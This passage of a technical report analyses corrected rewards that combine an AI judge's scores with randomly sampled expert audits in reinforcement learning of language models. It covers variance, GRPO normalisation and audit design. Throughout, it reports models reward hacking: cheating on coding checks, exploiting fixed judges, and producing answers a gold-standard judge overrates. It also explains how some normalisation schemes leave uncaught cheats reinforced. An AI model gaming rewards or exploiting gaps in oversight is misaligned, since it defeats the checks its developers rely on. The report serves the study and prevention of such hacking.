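In the 90% table, λ* is 0.44, so with 20 labels the estimated pass rate is on average 1.8 points too high. This happens because upward corrections outweigh downward ones. For example, if the 20 labels include no output that the judge fails, the sample's pass rate tends to be too high and needs a downward correction. But the judge's score doesn't vary in that sample, so the estimated covariance is zero and the pass rate isn't corrected. If the sample includes too many failures, the estimated covariance is large, and so is the upward correction.

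Developers should worry more about the direction of the bias in a corrected reward than about its size. In the earlier example, the judge scores an answer 0.75, the expert scores it 0.40, and the guess is 0.70. If the developers fit the line to this batch's 100 audits and the answer is among them, its low expert score pulls the line down at that point by about 1.4% of the 0.30 error. The residual shrinks by the same amount, so the correction is slightly too small.

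Over many lotteries, the answer's reward averages 0.404 instead of 0.400. With only 20 audits, it would average about 0.42. This bias is always a small remaining part of the guess's error, so it raises the rewards of outputs that the judge overrates. A model in training will tend to produce more of those outputs.

Reusing the labels also makes the result look more precise than it is. The usual variance estimate treats λ as if it had been fixed in advance and comes to

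(1/n) × [estimated Var(Y) − (estimated Cov(Y, J))²/Var(J)]

This variance estimate is never higher than the one for the labels alone, even when the judge's scores are random numbers. Chance always produces some covariance in a sample, and the formula treats it as a gain. Developers who compare the two estimates will therefore always conclude that the judge helped.

The error can also be large for good judges. For Gaussian data with Var(Y) = 1, ρ = 0.8 and 20 labels, the bracket averages 0.27, while its true value is 0.45. In the AlphaFold test, single-sample intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from cross-fitting or from the labels alone. When Mani and colleagues added noise to reduce the correlation to 0.48, the cross-fitting intervals contained the true value as often as those from the labels alone, but the single-sample intervals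 again did so less often.

Splitting the sample removes the bias because each λ is then a fixed number for the items it corrects. Simulation researchers proposed the same solution; Mani and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Nelson. The drawback is the higher threshold in the table.

Developers can reduce this added variance by splitting the audits less evenly. With ten parts, each fit uses 90% of the audits. For 20 audits and Gaussian scores, this lowers the judge–expert agreement needed for a corrected reward to beat audits alone from 0.35 to about 0.25. Developers can also leave out one audited output at a time and refit the line without it. This keeps each output's audit from affecting its own guess, and the split adds almost no variance because each fit uses all the other audits.

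### Coefficients from earlier batches

In training, the most natural source of λ and m is the audits from earlier batches, which avoid the bias without splitting the sample. A separate pilot does the same but requires extra labels.

This assumes that the relationship between judge and expert hasn't changed. A model in training keeps changing its outputs, and it may learn to exploit the judge, which lowers the correlation. The condition for a fixed λ then applies. If the old coefficient is 0.8, using it gives a higher variance than audits alone once the current slope drops below 0.4. With unit variances and a current slope of 0.3, the residual variance is 1.16, even if the developers keep m up to date.

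Using only recent audits limits the damage and adds little variance. For a Gaussian judge with ρ = 0.8, estimating the slope from the latest 100 audits by ordinary regression raises the residual variance by about 1%. Including much older audits gains very little and increases the risk. But if developers used those 100 audits to fit a separate λ for each of 20 topics, each fit would have five audits and would reduce variance only at correlations above 0.58.

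### Shrinking the coefficient towards zero

Developers can also multiply the estimated λ by a number between 0 and 1. This gives up some of the gain in exchange for less noise from the estimate. Let v be the cost of estimating λ as a share of Var(Y). If the estimate is right on average and comes from other outputs, the best multiplier is

ρ²/(ρ² + v)

With this multiplier, the judge helps whenever the correlation is nonzero. In the cross-fitting example with ρ = 0.3 and 20 labels, v is 0.12 and the best multiplier is 0.43. Using that multiplier turns a 3% loss into a 4% gain.

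The developers don't know ρ², which the formula requires. If they estimate it from the same few audits, the guarantee no longer holds. Using a fixed multiplier avoids this problem but assumes that the judge is weak. Halving every estimated λ lowers the threshold ρ for cross-fitting with 20 labels from 0.35 to 0.20. For a judge with ρ = 0.8, however, halving loses a quarter of the variance reduction, and the residual variance rises from 0.36 to 0.52, before adding the variance from estimating λ.

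If developers are sure that the judge's scores rise with the expert's, they can replace negative estimates with zero. A useless judge produces negative estimates about half the time, so this removes about half of the variance such a judge adds. But developers who do this would never notice that a judge's scale runs backwards.

When estimating many averages at once, developers can use the data to help determine the amount of shrinkage. Mani and colleagues cite a method by Li and Ignatiadis (2025) for that setting. It could suit developers who use a separate coefficient for each topic, if the topics have enough in common.

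### Switching the judge off below a threshold

A simpler rule is to set λ to zero when the correlation is too low. This works well if the developers know the correlation from a large set of earlier audits, but with a small sample it protects much less than it seems to.

Suppose the judge is useless and there are 20 Gaussian audits. Using the judge only when the estimated correlation exceeds the break-even value of 0.24 removes only about one-fifth of the added variance. The estimate exceeds that cutoff by chance in about a third of samples, and these account for the other four-fifths because their estimated λ is furthest from zero.

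A cutoff of 0.46 would remove more than three-quarters, but about 40% of the time it would also switch off a judge with a true correlation of 0.5, which is worth using.

Mani and colleagues suggest that developers state a plausible range for the judge's quality and calculate each method's variance across that range. They don't offer a rule for picking the best method without any assumption about the judge, because they think such a rule would repeat the original mistake. In their illustration for a pass/fail judge, no single method is best across the range with 20 labels, but PPI++ with cross-fitting is best throughout with 50.

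The problem is easier to avoid in a training run, because audits accumulate. Developers can start with audits alone and add the judge after the first hundred or so. At that point, even a useless judge would increase the variance from audits alone by only about 1%, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by about a quarter. If failures are rare, developers should wait until the audits include a few dozen failures.

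## Which correlation matters in a training update

The savings calculated so far concern the variance of the reward itself. But training uses each reward only as a multiplier, often after subtracting the average reward of other outputs. Both steps change which of the judge's errors matter, and therefore which correlation developers should measure.

Language models usually learn from rewards through a *policy gradient*. For each output, the training program computes s, the gradient of the output's log-probability. This list has one number per model parameter and gives the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. The program multiplies s by the output's reward and averages the products over the batch to get the update. When the rewards are the expert's scores, the update points, on average, in the direction that raises the expert's average score fastest.

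### The noise in an update

Since the corrected reward R averages to Y for each output, Rs averages to Ys and the update stays right on average. For a fixed output, the lottery gives the reward a variance of ((1 − p)/p) × D², as before. In the update, each parameter gets this variance times the square of its entry in s. Write ‖s‖² for the sum of the squared entries. Adding up over the parameters and averaging over outputs gives

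audit noise in the update = ((1 − p)/p) × E[D²‖s‖²]

For a batch of N outputs with independent audits, the noise in the average is this divided by N. The formula is derived here. In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove a related bound for policy gradients that use learned predictions of the reward. If the predictions are never off by more than ε, they add variance of at most ε² times the Fisher information, which measures the average squared size of the gradient.

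The best λ and m now minimise E[D²‖s‖²], so the fit is again weighted least squares, with ‖s‖² as the weight (multiplied by (1 − p)/p if the audit probability varies). Using the judge removes a share of the audit noise equal to the square of the *weighted* correlation. The judge's errors add the most noise on outputs with large gradients.

The closest published parallel is work on the baseline, the number that training programs subtract from rewards to reduce noise. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the update, which is the average reward weighted by ‖s‖². *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the baseline has to be most accurate for outputs with large gradients.

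A tiny example, also worked out here, shows how much the weights can matter. A model answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the correct answer. Then s is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, so the squared gradients are 0.01 and 0.81. The expert scores the answers 1 and 0. For the reward itself, the best constant without a judge was the plain average, 0.9. For the update it is the weighted average:

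m = (0.9 × 0.01 × 1)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.1

E[D²‖s‖²] is 0.009 with no constant. Setting m = 0.1 lowers it to 0.008, but m = 0.9 makes it worse, at 0.066. Real models write long answers and have many parameters, so the size of the gradient is usually much less related to whether the answer is right than in this example.

### Which outputs have large gradients

Gradients are larger for long outputs and for outputs with surprising words. *The Optimal Token Baseline* approximates the squared gradient for each token (a word or part of a word) by

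1 − 2 × (probability of the chosen token) + (sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens)

With two possible tokens, the squared length of the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 0.0002 if the model gave that token a probability of 99%, 0.5 if it gave 50%, and 1.62 if it gave 10%. This can be calculated from probabilities the model already produces, whereas exact gradients with respect to the model's parameters would need a separate calculation for every output.

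Hao and colleagues use a cruder rule: ‖s‖² is proportional to the length of the output if the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular and similar in size. Suppose half the answers have 200 tokens and half have 800, so their weights are 1 and 4. A judge with a mean squared residual of 0.01 on short answers and 0.04 on long ones gives E[D²‖s‖²] = 0.085. If the two residuals are swapped, it drops to 0.04. The unweighted mean squared residual is 0.025 in both cases.

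Length normalisation reverses this. The original version of GRPO, a common training method explained below, divides each output's contribution by its length. Under the same rule, the squared size of a contribution is then inversely proportional to length, so errors on short answers matter most and the two totals above are swapped. Developers should therefore take the weights from the gradient that their training program uses.

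It is less clear how much the weighting helps in practice. Hao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with a length-weighted average as the baseline and compared it with ordinary GRPO. With one attempt per problem, accuracy differed by about half a point or less on three benchmarks. Their method also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the baseline may not explain even that small difference. *The Optimal Token Baseline* reports much larger benefits from a weighted baseline that changes from token to token, which let four outputs per prompt match the performance of 32. Neither paper fits a coefficient for a judge, and the weighting may have little effect on λ. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.9 on short answers and 0.5 on long ones, weights of 1 and 4 lower the best coefficient only from 0.7 to 0.58.

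### The baseline and the constant do different jobs

A *baseline* is a number b that the training program subtracts from the finished reward, so that the update uses (R − b)s. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because s averages to zero for each prompt. This follows from the fact that the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others.

The constant m sits inside the correction instead. The difference shows in the variance of the update (worked out here):

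Var((Y − b)s) + ((1 − p)/p) × E[D²‖s‖²]

The first term is the noise that would remain if the expert scored everything, and the baseline b can reduce it. But D = Y − m − λJ doesn't contain b, so no baseline reduces the audit noise.

Without a judge, and with p = 0.1 and m = 0, the earlier answer gets a reward of 7 or 0, depending on the lottery. Its expert score is 0.7. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 from the reward leaves the two possible values 7 apart, whereas setting m to 0.6 reduces the gap to 1. A developer who uses the usual baseline without m therefore removes none of the avoidable audit noise.

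Pan and colleagues note that the plain average is not the optimal baseline and can even increase the variance it is meant to reduce. In the yes/no example with an expert who scores everything, the variance of the update is 0.0009 without a baseline, 0.0576 with the average score of 0.9 as the baseline, and zero with a baseline of 0.1.

The two constants also leave the average update unchanged under different conditions. A baseline does so only if s averages to zero, which fails when the program divides each contribution by the output's length. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) shows that subtracting a baseline then changes the average update. The constant m cancels over the audit lottery for each output separately, so it still cancels under length normalisation.

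### What group centring cancels

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples K responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so each response's *advantage* is its reward minus that average. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, but we omit that step for now, as Dr. GRPO does. Because the average includes the response's own reward, subtracting it shrinks the expected update by a fraction 1/K without changing its direction.

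Centring removes anything that all the responses to a prompt have in common. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) analyse a pass/fail verifier whose error rates vary between prompts. Before centring, the verifier's average score for a prompt is the rate at which it passes bad responses, plus the true pass rate multiplied by one minus the sum of its two error rates. Centring cancels the first term, but the multiplier remains and weakens the training signal.

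With corrected rewards, developers can draw each response for audit separately with probability p, or draw whole groups with probability p and have the expert score every response in them. The expected number of expert scores is the same either way. Li and colleagues prove that the average update is also the same, provided the program only centres the rewards, so the choice affects only the noise in the update.

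Suppose the judge scores all eight responses to a prompt 0.2 too high, and the reward uses its raw scores (λ = 1 and m = 0) with p = 0.1. If the lottery picks the whole group, every reward and the group's average fall by 2, so no advantage changes. If it picks a single response, that response's reward falls by 2 but the group's average falls by only 0.25. That response's advantage therefore falls by 1.75 and the other seven advantages each rise by 0.25, although the judge made the same error on all eight.

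The general formulas are worked out here. The audit noise that one group adds to the update is

- single responses: ((1 − p)/p) × Σ Dᵢ²‖sᵢ − s̄‖²
- whole groups: ((1 − p)/p) × ‖Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)sᵢ‖²

where Σ adds up the group's responses and a bar marks the group's average. The first contains the full residual Dᵢ. The second contains only its difference from the group's average, so any error that the responses share disappears, and so does m.

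When audits cover whole groups, λ should therefore be based on differences between responses to the same prompt. Its best value is the within-prompt covariance of the two scores divided by the judge's within-prompt variance, and the judge then removes a share of the audit noise equal to the square of the *within-prompt* correlation. When audits cover single responses and all prompts share one m, the relevant correlation is the *pooled* correlation over all responses. Both statements ignore differences in gradient size, which would add weights as before.

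Developers who audit single responses can also remove the prompt-level errors by setting m separately for each prompt, but they would need to know the expert's average score for that prompt. A practical substitute, worked out here, is to predict that average from the judge's, with separate coefficients for the group's average and for each response's deviation from it:

guess = m + λ_B J̄ + λ_W (J − J̄)

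The guess still uses only judge scores and coefficients fixed in advance, so the reward stays unbiased.

Whole-group audits are noisier when the judge's errors push the parameters in a consistent direction, because the products between different responses in the formula's squared sum then don't average out. For example, if the judge overrates a particular phrase, every response that contains it pushes the parameters the same way. A whole-group audit applies all of that group's corrections at once, multiplied by 1/p, while most groups get none. This noise grows with the square of the group's size, whereas separate lotteries spread it across the batch.

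However, separate lotteries make it random which of several similar responses the expert catches. Li and colleagues measured this effect using fixed penalties for cheating instead of corrections divided by p. They took batches of 16 prompts with 16 responses each, randomly reassigned the advantages among the cheating responses within each group, and calculated how far the update then moved the model toward or away from cheating. Under a rule that can audit part of a group, reassignment typically changed this movement by 2.2 times its average size in one set of batches and 0.85 times in another. Under whole-group audits, reassignment changed nothing because all the cheating responses in a group had the same advantage.

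### When a correlation of 0.8 misleads

Suppose both scores have variance 1, and 80% of that variance lies between prompts, because some prompts are easy and others hard. The correlation between the judge's and the expert's prompt averages is 0.925. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation is only 0.3. The pooled correlation is

0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.80

which suggests a coefficient of 0.8 and a 64% reduction in audit noise. But if the expert scores whole groups, only the within-prompt fifth of the variance counts. The mean squared residual there, compared with audits alone, is

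1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8² = 1.16

so the judge raises the audit noise by 16%. The coefficient is too large by the earlier rule, since it exceeds twice the within-prompt slope. With the right coefficient, 0.3, the ratio is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the judge saves 9%.

The table compares the audit designs for the same number of expert scores. It assumes that gradient sizes are unrelated to the scores and that the judge's errors have no consistent direction. The figures are worked out here, relative to single-response audits without a judge:

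| Audit design | No judge | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses, one m for all prompts | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Single responses, a separate m for each prompt | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Whole groups | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With single-response audits and one coefficient, the judge reduces the noise by 64%, to 0.36, mostly by predicting which prompts are easy. Whole-group audits without a judge reduce it further, to 0.20. Using separate coefficients for averages and deviations (0.925 and 0.3) lowers the single-response figure to 0.30.

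### Pooled and within-prompt correlation in real judges

Real judges can show a similar gap. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four Llama responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Each response also had a reference score from an existing dataset. The correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but 0.27 within prompts (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30). Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

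The test measured how well the judge could pick the best of four responses. Its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have achieved. Landesberg didn't train a model on the scores, but the figures are enough to estimate how much the judge would reduce the variance of corrected rewards.

With whole-group audits, the judge removes about 7% of the audit noise (0.27², the squared within-prompt correlation), rather than the 22% suggested by the squared pooled correlation. Even that reduction depends on using the right coefficient. The published figures imply a best coefficient of about 0.82 for the pooled scores and 0.40 within prompts (calculated here from rounded values). Because the pooled coefficient is about twice the within-prompt one, a developer who used it with whole-group audits would get no noise reduction from the judge.

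The correlation could be even lower in training. The responses came from models of different sizes and from different system prompts, whereas the responses in a GRPO group come from a single model and may differ less in quality.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and its picks captured 61% of the possible improvement instead of 21%. In pairs where the separate scores tied but the references differed, direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. Developers could use this in a corrected reward by setting J to the share of other responses in the group that a response beats. The expert's correction would work as before. But direct comparison takes more judge calls, and its advantage was less consistent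 when the judge had to choose among four responses on a limited budget.

The pooled correlation can also make a judge look worse than it is when the judge's scores vary between prompts in ways that the human ratings do not. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, the share was about zero for the human ratings, but 34 to 64% for six reward models, 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

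The usual training method for reward models helps explain this. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so training doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt.

If half of a judge's variance lies between prompts and none of the expert's does, the pooled correlation is only 71% of the within-prompt correlation (this report's calculation). A judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.6 would then have a pooled correlation of 0.42. Based on the pooled correlation, the judge would seem to remove 18% of the audit noise, but it could remove 36% under whole-group audits. The pooled coefficient would also be half the correct one, and using it would lose a quarter of the possible reduction.

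Subtracting each prompt's average judge score can remove useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts in the original HelpSteer dataset, where 26% of the variance in human ratings was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated responses, lowered the selected responses' average human rating for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4.

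They also tried separate coefficients for the prompt's average and the response's deviation, as in the two-part guess above. On held-out prompts, this changed the average rating by at most 0.02 compared with the raw scores. Their goal was selection rather than lower variance, so the two-part guess might still help in single-response audits. But the result suggests that developers should check it on new prompts before relying on it.

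### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks the correction

The original GRPO divides each centred reward by the standard deviation of its group. El Mansouri and colleagues explain that this evens out the size of the advantages across prompts and makes training more stable, although it favours some levels of difficulty over others. With corrected rewards, the division also removes the guarantee that the update is right on average, because a large correction raises its group's standard deviation and is then divided by that larger number.

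In a group of eight medical answers, the judge scores each one 0.70. Each answer has a probability of p = 0.1 of being selected for expert scoring, and one is selected. If the expert gives it 0.40, its corrected reward is −2.30. After subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, its advantage is −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35. If the expert gives it 0.69 instead, its reward is 0.60, but its advantage is still −2.47. When the other rewards are equal, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the disagreement and keeps only its sign.

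Li and colleagues prove the general result. As one reward in a group of K falls without limit and the others stay within a fixed range, its advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K and each of the others approaches 1/√K. No advantage can exceed (K − 1)/√K in absolute value, which is 2.47 for a group of eight. The correction has to grow as audits become rarer, but the advantage stays within this bound.

Their worked example uses the Countdown-Code rewards given earlier, with a caught cheat at −5.94. A group contains four cheats and four honest failures, which earn 0.2 each. If the expert catches one cheat, that cheat gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught cheats get +0.59 and the failures get +0.17. The update therefore still reinforces the uncaught cheats more than the honest failures.

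To measure the overall effect, Li and colleagues add up the advantages of the cheats and divide by the size of the group. A negative total pushes the model away from cheating. Averaged over the lottery, the totals are:

| | Centred only | Centred and divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every passing response | −0.25 | −0.468 |
| Corrected rewards, p = 0.28 | −0.25 | +0.016 |

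Without any audits, the total with division would be +0.468. The corrections therefore cancel the reward for cheating but do not reverse it. As p approaches zero, the total returns to its unaudited value, no matter how large the corrections become.

The simplest solution is to leave out the division. If developers want to equalise the groups, they can divide by a number that doesn't depend on the lottery, such as the standard deviation of the guesses in the group. The average update is then the expert's centred scores divided by that number (worked out here). The divisor needs a minimum value, because the standard deviation is zero when the judge gives every response in a group the same score.

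Another option is to normalise first and correct afterwards. Li and colleagues analyse a method from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that does this for whole groups. The program first calculates advantages from the judge's scores. If the lottery picks the group, the program also calculates advantages from the expert's scores and adds the difference (expert minus judge), divided by the audit probability, to the judge's advantages. Neither set of advantages depends on the lottery's outcome, so the result averages to the expert's advantages.

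This method can also use a coefficient λ, an extension worked out in this report. It multiplies the advantages from the judge's scores by λ and corrects what remains. If both the judge's and the expert's scores vary in every group, normalisation gives them the same spread within each group, so the best λ is the average within-group correlation. It does not depend on the pooled correlation.

None of these changes makes the whole training step exactly unbiased. Li and colleagues note that clipping large gradients and adaptive optimizers (which rescale the update for each parameter) are also nonlinear, so noise in the update can still change the average step the model takes.

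## What training runs with corrected rewards show

The variance formulas predict how noisy a corrected reward is, but not how much the noise harms the trained model. Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because one of their training methods uses exactly the corrected reward with λ = 1 and m = 0. Other researchers have trained models with random audits, but they use the audit results differently.

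### A corrected reward in a coding task

Li and colleagues train models with 4 billion and 3 billion parameters in two coding environments, LeetCode and Countdown-Code. Their weak check is the judge and their strong check is the expert. The expert covers 33% of the passing responses in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. Each run lasts 40 training steps and starts from a model that already cheats in about a quarter of its responses.

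They tried the corrected reward only in Countdown-Code, with the rewards given earlier: J is 1.2 for a pass, 0.2 for a well-formed failure and 0 for a malformed response, and Y is the same except for cheats, which get −0.8. A caught cheat receives

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/p

which is J + (Y − J)/p, and every other response keeps J. The strong check never passes a response that the weak one fails, so the residual of a failed response is always zero. Auditing only the passing responses therefore leaves the reward unbiased.

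Cheats have a residual of −2 and all other responses have a residual of 0. With p = 0.28 and a cheating rate of 25%, the audit noise is

(0.72/0.28) × 0.25 × 4 = 2.57

This is a standard deviation of 1.6, while the rewards of a correct answer and an honest failure differ by only 1.0. The noise is proportional to the cheating rate:

| Share of responses that cheat | Mean squared residual | Audit noise | Standard deviation |
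|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 2.57 | 1.60 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

In the first of three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), cheating averaged 6.45% over the 40 steps and 0.82% over the last ten. The average noise was therefore about 0.66, and most of it occurred early in the run.

A better coefficient, which Li and colleagues didn't try, would have reduced the early noise. Suppose 40% of responses are correct, which is typical of these runs, and 25% are cheats. The average expert score of a passing response is then 0.43, not 1.2. Leaving malformed responses aside, a guess of 0.43 for passes and 0.2 for failures corresponds to λ = 0.23 and m = 0.15. These values would lower the audit noise from 2.57 to 1.58 with the same audits and the same average reward.

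The expert's score for a cheat also affects the noise. If cheats get 0.2, the same as honest failures, the residual is −1 and the noise is a quarter as large. But nothing then pushes the model away from cheating in a group that contains only cheats and failures. At the end of the one run with this score, the model still cheated in 14.7% of its responses.

### What the noise seems to have cost

Li and colleagues compare the corrected reward mainly with their own method, low-pass auditing, which starts with the prompts where the fewest responses pass. It audits whole groups and gives each cheat it catches a reward of −0.8, without dividing by p. The method is biased because uncaught cheats keep their reward of 1.2 and no correction offsets it.

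The method works because it concentrates audits where cheating gives the largest advantage. In a group of eight, after the usual division by the standard deviation, a single uncaught cheat among seven failures has an advantage of 2.47. If seven of the eight cheat and go uncaught, each has an advantage of only 0.35.

Both methods brought cheating below 1% by the end of every run. But the models trained on the corrected reward solved fewer new problems. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 held-out Countdown-Code problems, relative to low-pass auditing with the same seed:

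| Training method | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Strong check on every passing response | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |
| Corrected reward | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Group-level correction, same probability for every group | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Group-level correction, reallocated audits | −1.2 (one seed) |
| Random whole groups, fixed penalty | −5.3 (one seed) |

With low-pass auditing, the model solved about 52% of the problems in the second and third seeds, so these losses are large. In the first seed, the model lost slightly more accuracy with the corrected reward than with random auditing and a fixed penalty, under which it still cheated in about half of its responses.

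The group-level correction, which calculates advantages first and corrects them afterwards, provides the best evidence that noise is responsible. Its average update on a given batch equals that of a full audit, and the full audit did about as well as low-pass auditing. So the correction's average update wasn't the problem.

Li and colleagues then kept the same correction but audited groups with few passing responses more often, using probabilities chosen to reduce the variance. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points and nearly closed the gap. They used 5,250 strong checks outside the training budget of 1,498 to help choose the probabilities, so the run shows the effect of reducing noise but not how many checks the method would need in practice.

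The corrections may harm training because they are so large. In a group with four cheats and four honest failures, a full audit gives each honest failure an advantage of +0.94. The group-level correction at p = 0.28 gives each one about +5.7 if the lottery picks the group and −0.94 otherwise. The average matches the full audit, but an occasional update strongly reinforces failed answers. With the corrected reward, one caught cheat lowers its group's average by 0.89, which raises the advantage of each of the other seven responses by the same amount, whether or not they are correct.

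### What the comparison leaves open

The evidence against the corrected reward itself is less direct. Its exact target is a full audit without division by the standard deviation, but Li and colleagues don't report a training run with that setup. They also didn't reduce the corrected reward's noise while keeping everything else the same.

Low-pass auditing used the division by the standard deviation and the corrected reward did not. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because low-pass auditing's lead grew without the division, to 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds tested on held-out problems. Late cheating under the corrected reward was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it (one seed), as the earlier analysis of normalisation would predict.

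Longer answers explain part of the gap between the corrected reward and low-pass auditing. The corrected reward left 3.3 to 13.9% of answers unfinished at the length limit, compared with 0.2 to 1.6% for low-pass auditing. Among finished answers, the gap was 4.5 to 5.9 points. Doubling the length limit rescued only 9 of the 1,779 unfinished answers.

Noise might cause the harm through gradient clipping and the adaptive optimizer, but Li and colleagues say they haven't identified which part of the randomness hurts. With three seeds, the difference in held-out accuracy has a p-value of 0.04.

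These results don't mean that developers should stop dividing by p. In Countdown-Code, random audits with a fixed penalty gave cheating an average reward of 1.2 − 0.28 × 2, or 0.64, which was still higher than the 0.2 for an honest failure. Cheating reached 50% late in training, although this run also differed from the corrected reward in that it audited whole groups and divided by the standard deviation.

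In LeetCode, low-pass auditing failed when the budget fell to 10% of passing responses: late cheating was 40% and 45% in two seeds. With the group-level correction at the same budget, it was 0.8% (one seed). When audits are that rare, the bias of low-pass auditing can do more harm than the noise of the correction. At the larger budget, the two methods had similar held-out accuracy in LeetCode, but accuracy barely changed even when cheating was widespread, so this comparison could hardly have detected any harm from noise.

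### Random audits at low rates

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores and audited random responses with two larger reward models. They don't use the corrected reward. An unaudited response gets J. An audited one gets

Y − F × max(0, J − Y − t)

where F sets the size of the fine and t is a tolerance for overrating. The expert's score simply replaces the judge's, with no division by p. Only the fine grows as audits become rarer, because they kept pF = 1.

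For a response that the judge overrates by more than t, the average reward is Y + t − p(J − Y). The model can therefore keep up to about t of the reward it gets from being overrated, but gains nothing from being overrated further. This average is biased but changes only modestly between p = 0.02 and p = 0.2. The noise from the fine changes much more, since the multiplier (1 − p)/p falls from 49 to 4. The experiment is therefore a rough test of audit noise at a nearly constant average reward.

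Wang and colleagues measured how often two independent language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Audit probability | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.708 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 |

The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. At p = 0.02, audits halved the share of the judge's reward gain that the expert's score didn't support, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the answers were hardly better than without audits. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 at p = 0.02, compared with −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. The paper attributes part of the difference in win rates to this variance, since a few fined responses dominated the updates.

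More audits also bring more expert scores into training, which could improve the model even without the fine. At p = 0.05, replacing scores without the fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.2 points with the fine. So the extra expert scores explain only part of the benefit at that rate. There was no similar control at p = 0.2, where the extra scores would matter more.

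### Correcting the gradient instead of the reward

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin keep the judge's score as the reward. They divide by the audit probability when they use the audits to estimate the direction in which the model would cheat less. The training program adds a step in that direction, after removing the part of the step that would change how fast the judge's average score rises.

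The correction was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that rewrites strings of digits, with a weak check that looks at only part of the answer. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the weak check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited. Audit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 also reduced cheating, and at 0.25 the model got 95.2% right, two points less than with full auditing.

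The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step. With a version adapted to account for the optimizer, the cheating rate late in training was still 65%. One likely reason is that the judge's uncorrected score keeps rewarding cheating, so the added step has to outweigh that reward.

### How training changes the correlation

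A model in training may learn to exploit the judge. The judge then gives high scores to both good and bad answers, and ρ falls.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small models that solved school mathematics problems. Their only reward came from a judge that stayed fixed during training. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and then tracked how many wrong answers it accepted. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the results included:

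| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | In steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

These figures imply that the 3-billion-parameter judge's correlation with correctness started at about 0.47. Later it was at most about 0.24, even if the judge had come to accept every correct answer.

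A judge's results on a fixed test set don't reliably predict how well it will work as a source of training rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" judge. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't. After this training, the two types differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard. But when each type supplied the rewards for training another model, the judges that didn't reason gave the model higher and higher scores while its scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall.

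The models trained with reasoning judges also scored well on the gold standard, but partly because they learned to write answers that it overrated. When this happens, the judge and the expert can stay highly correlated while both are wrong, and more audits by the same expert would not reveal the error.

A corrected reward should make this kind of drift less likely, since overrated outputs earn only Y on average. Li and colleagues' results allow a comparison. If both checks count as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

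ρ² = C(1 − P)/(P(1 − C))

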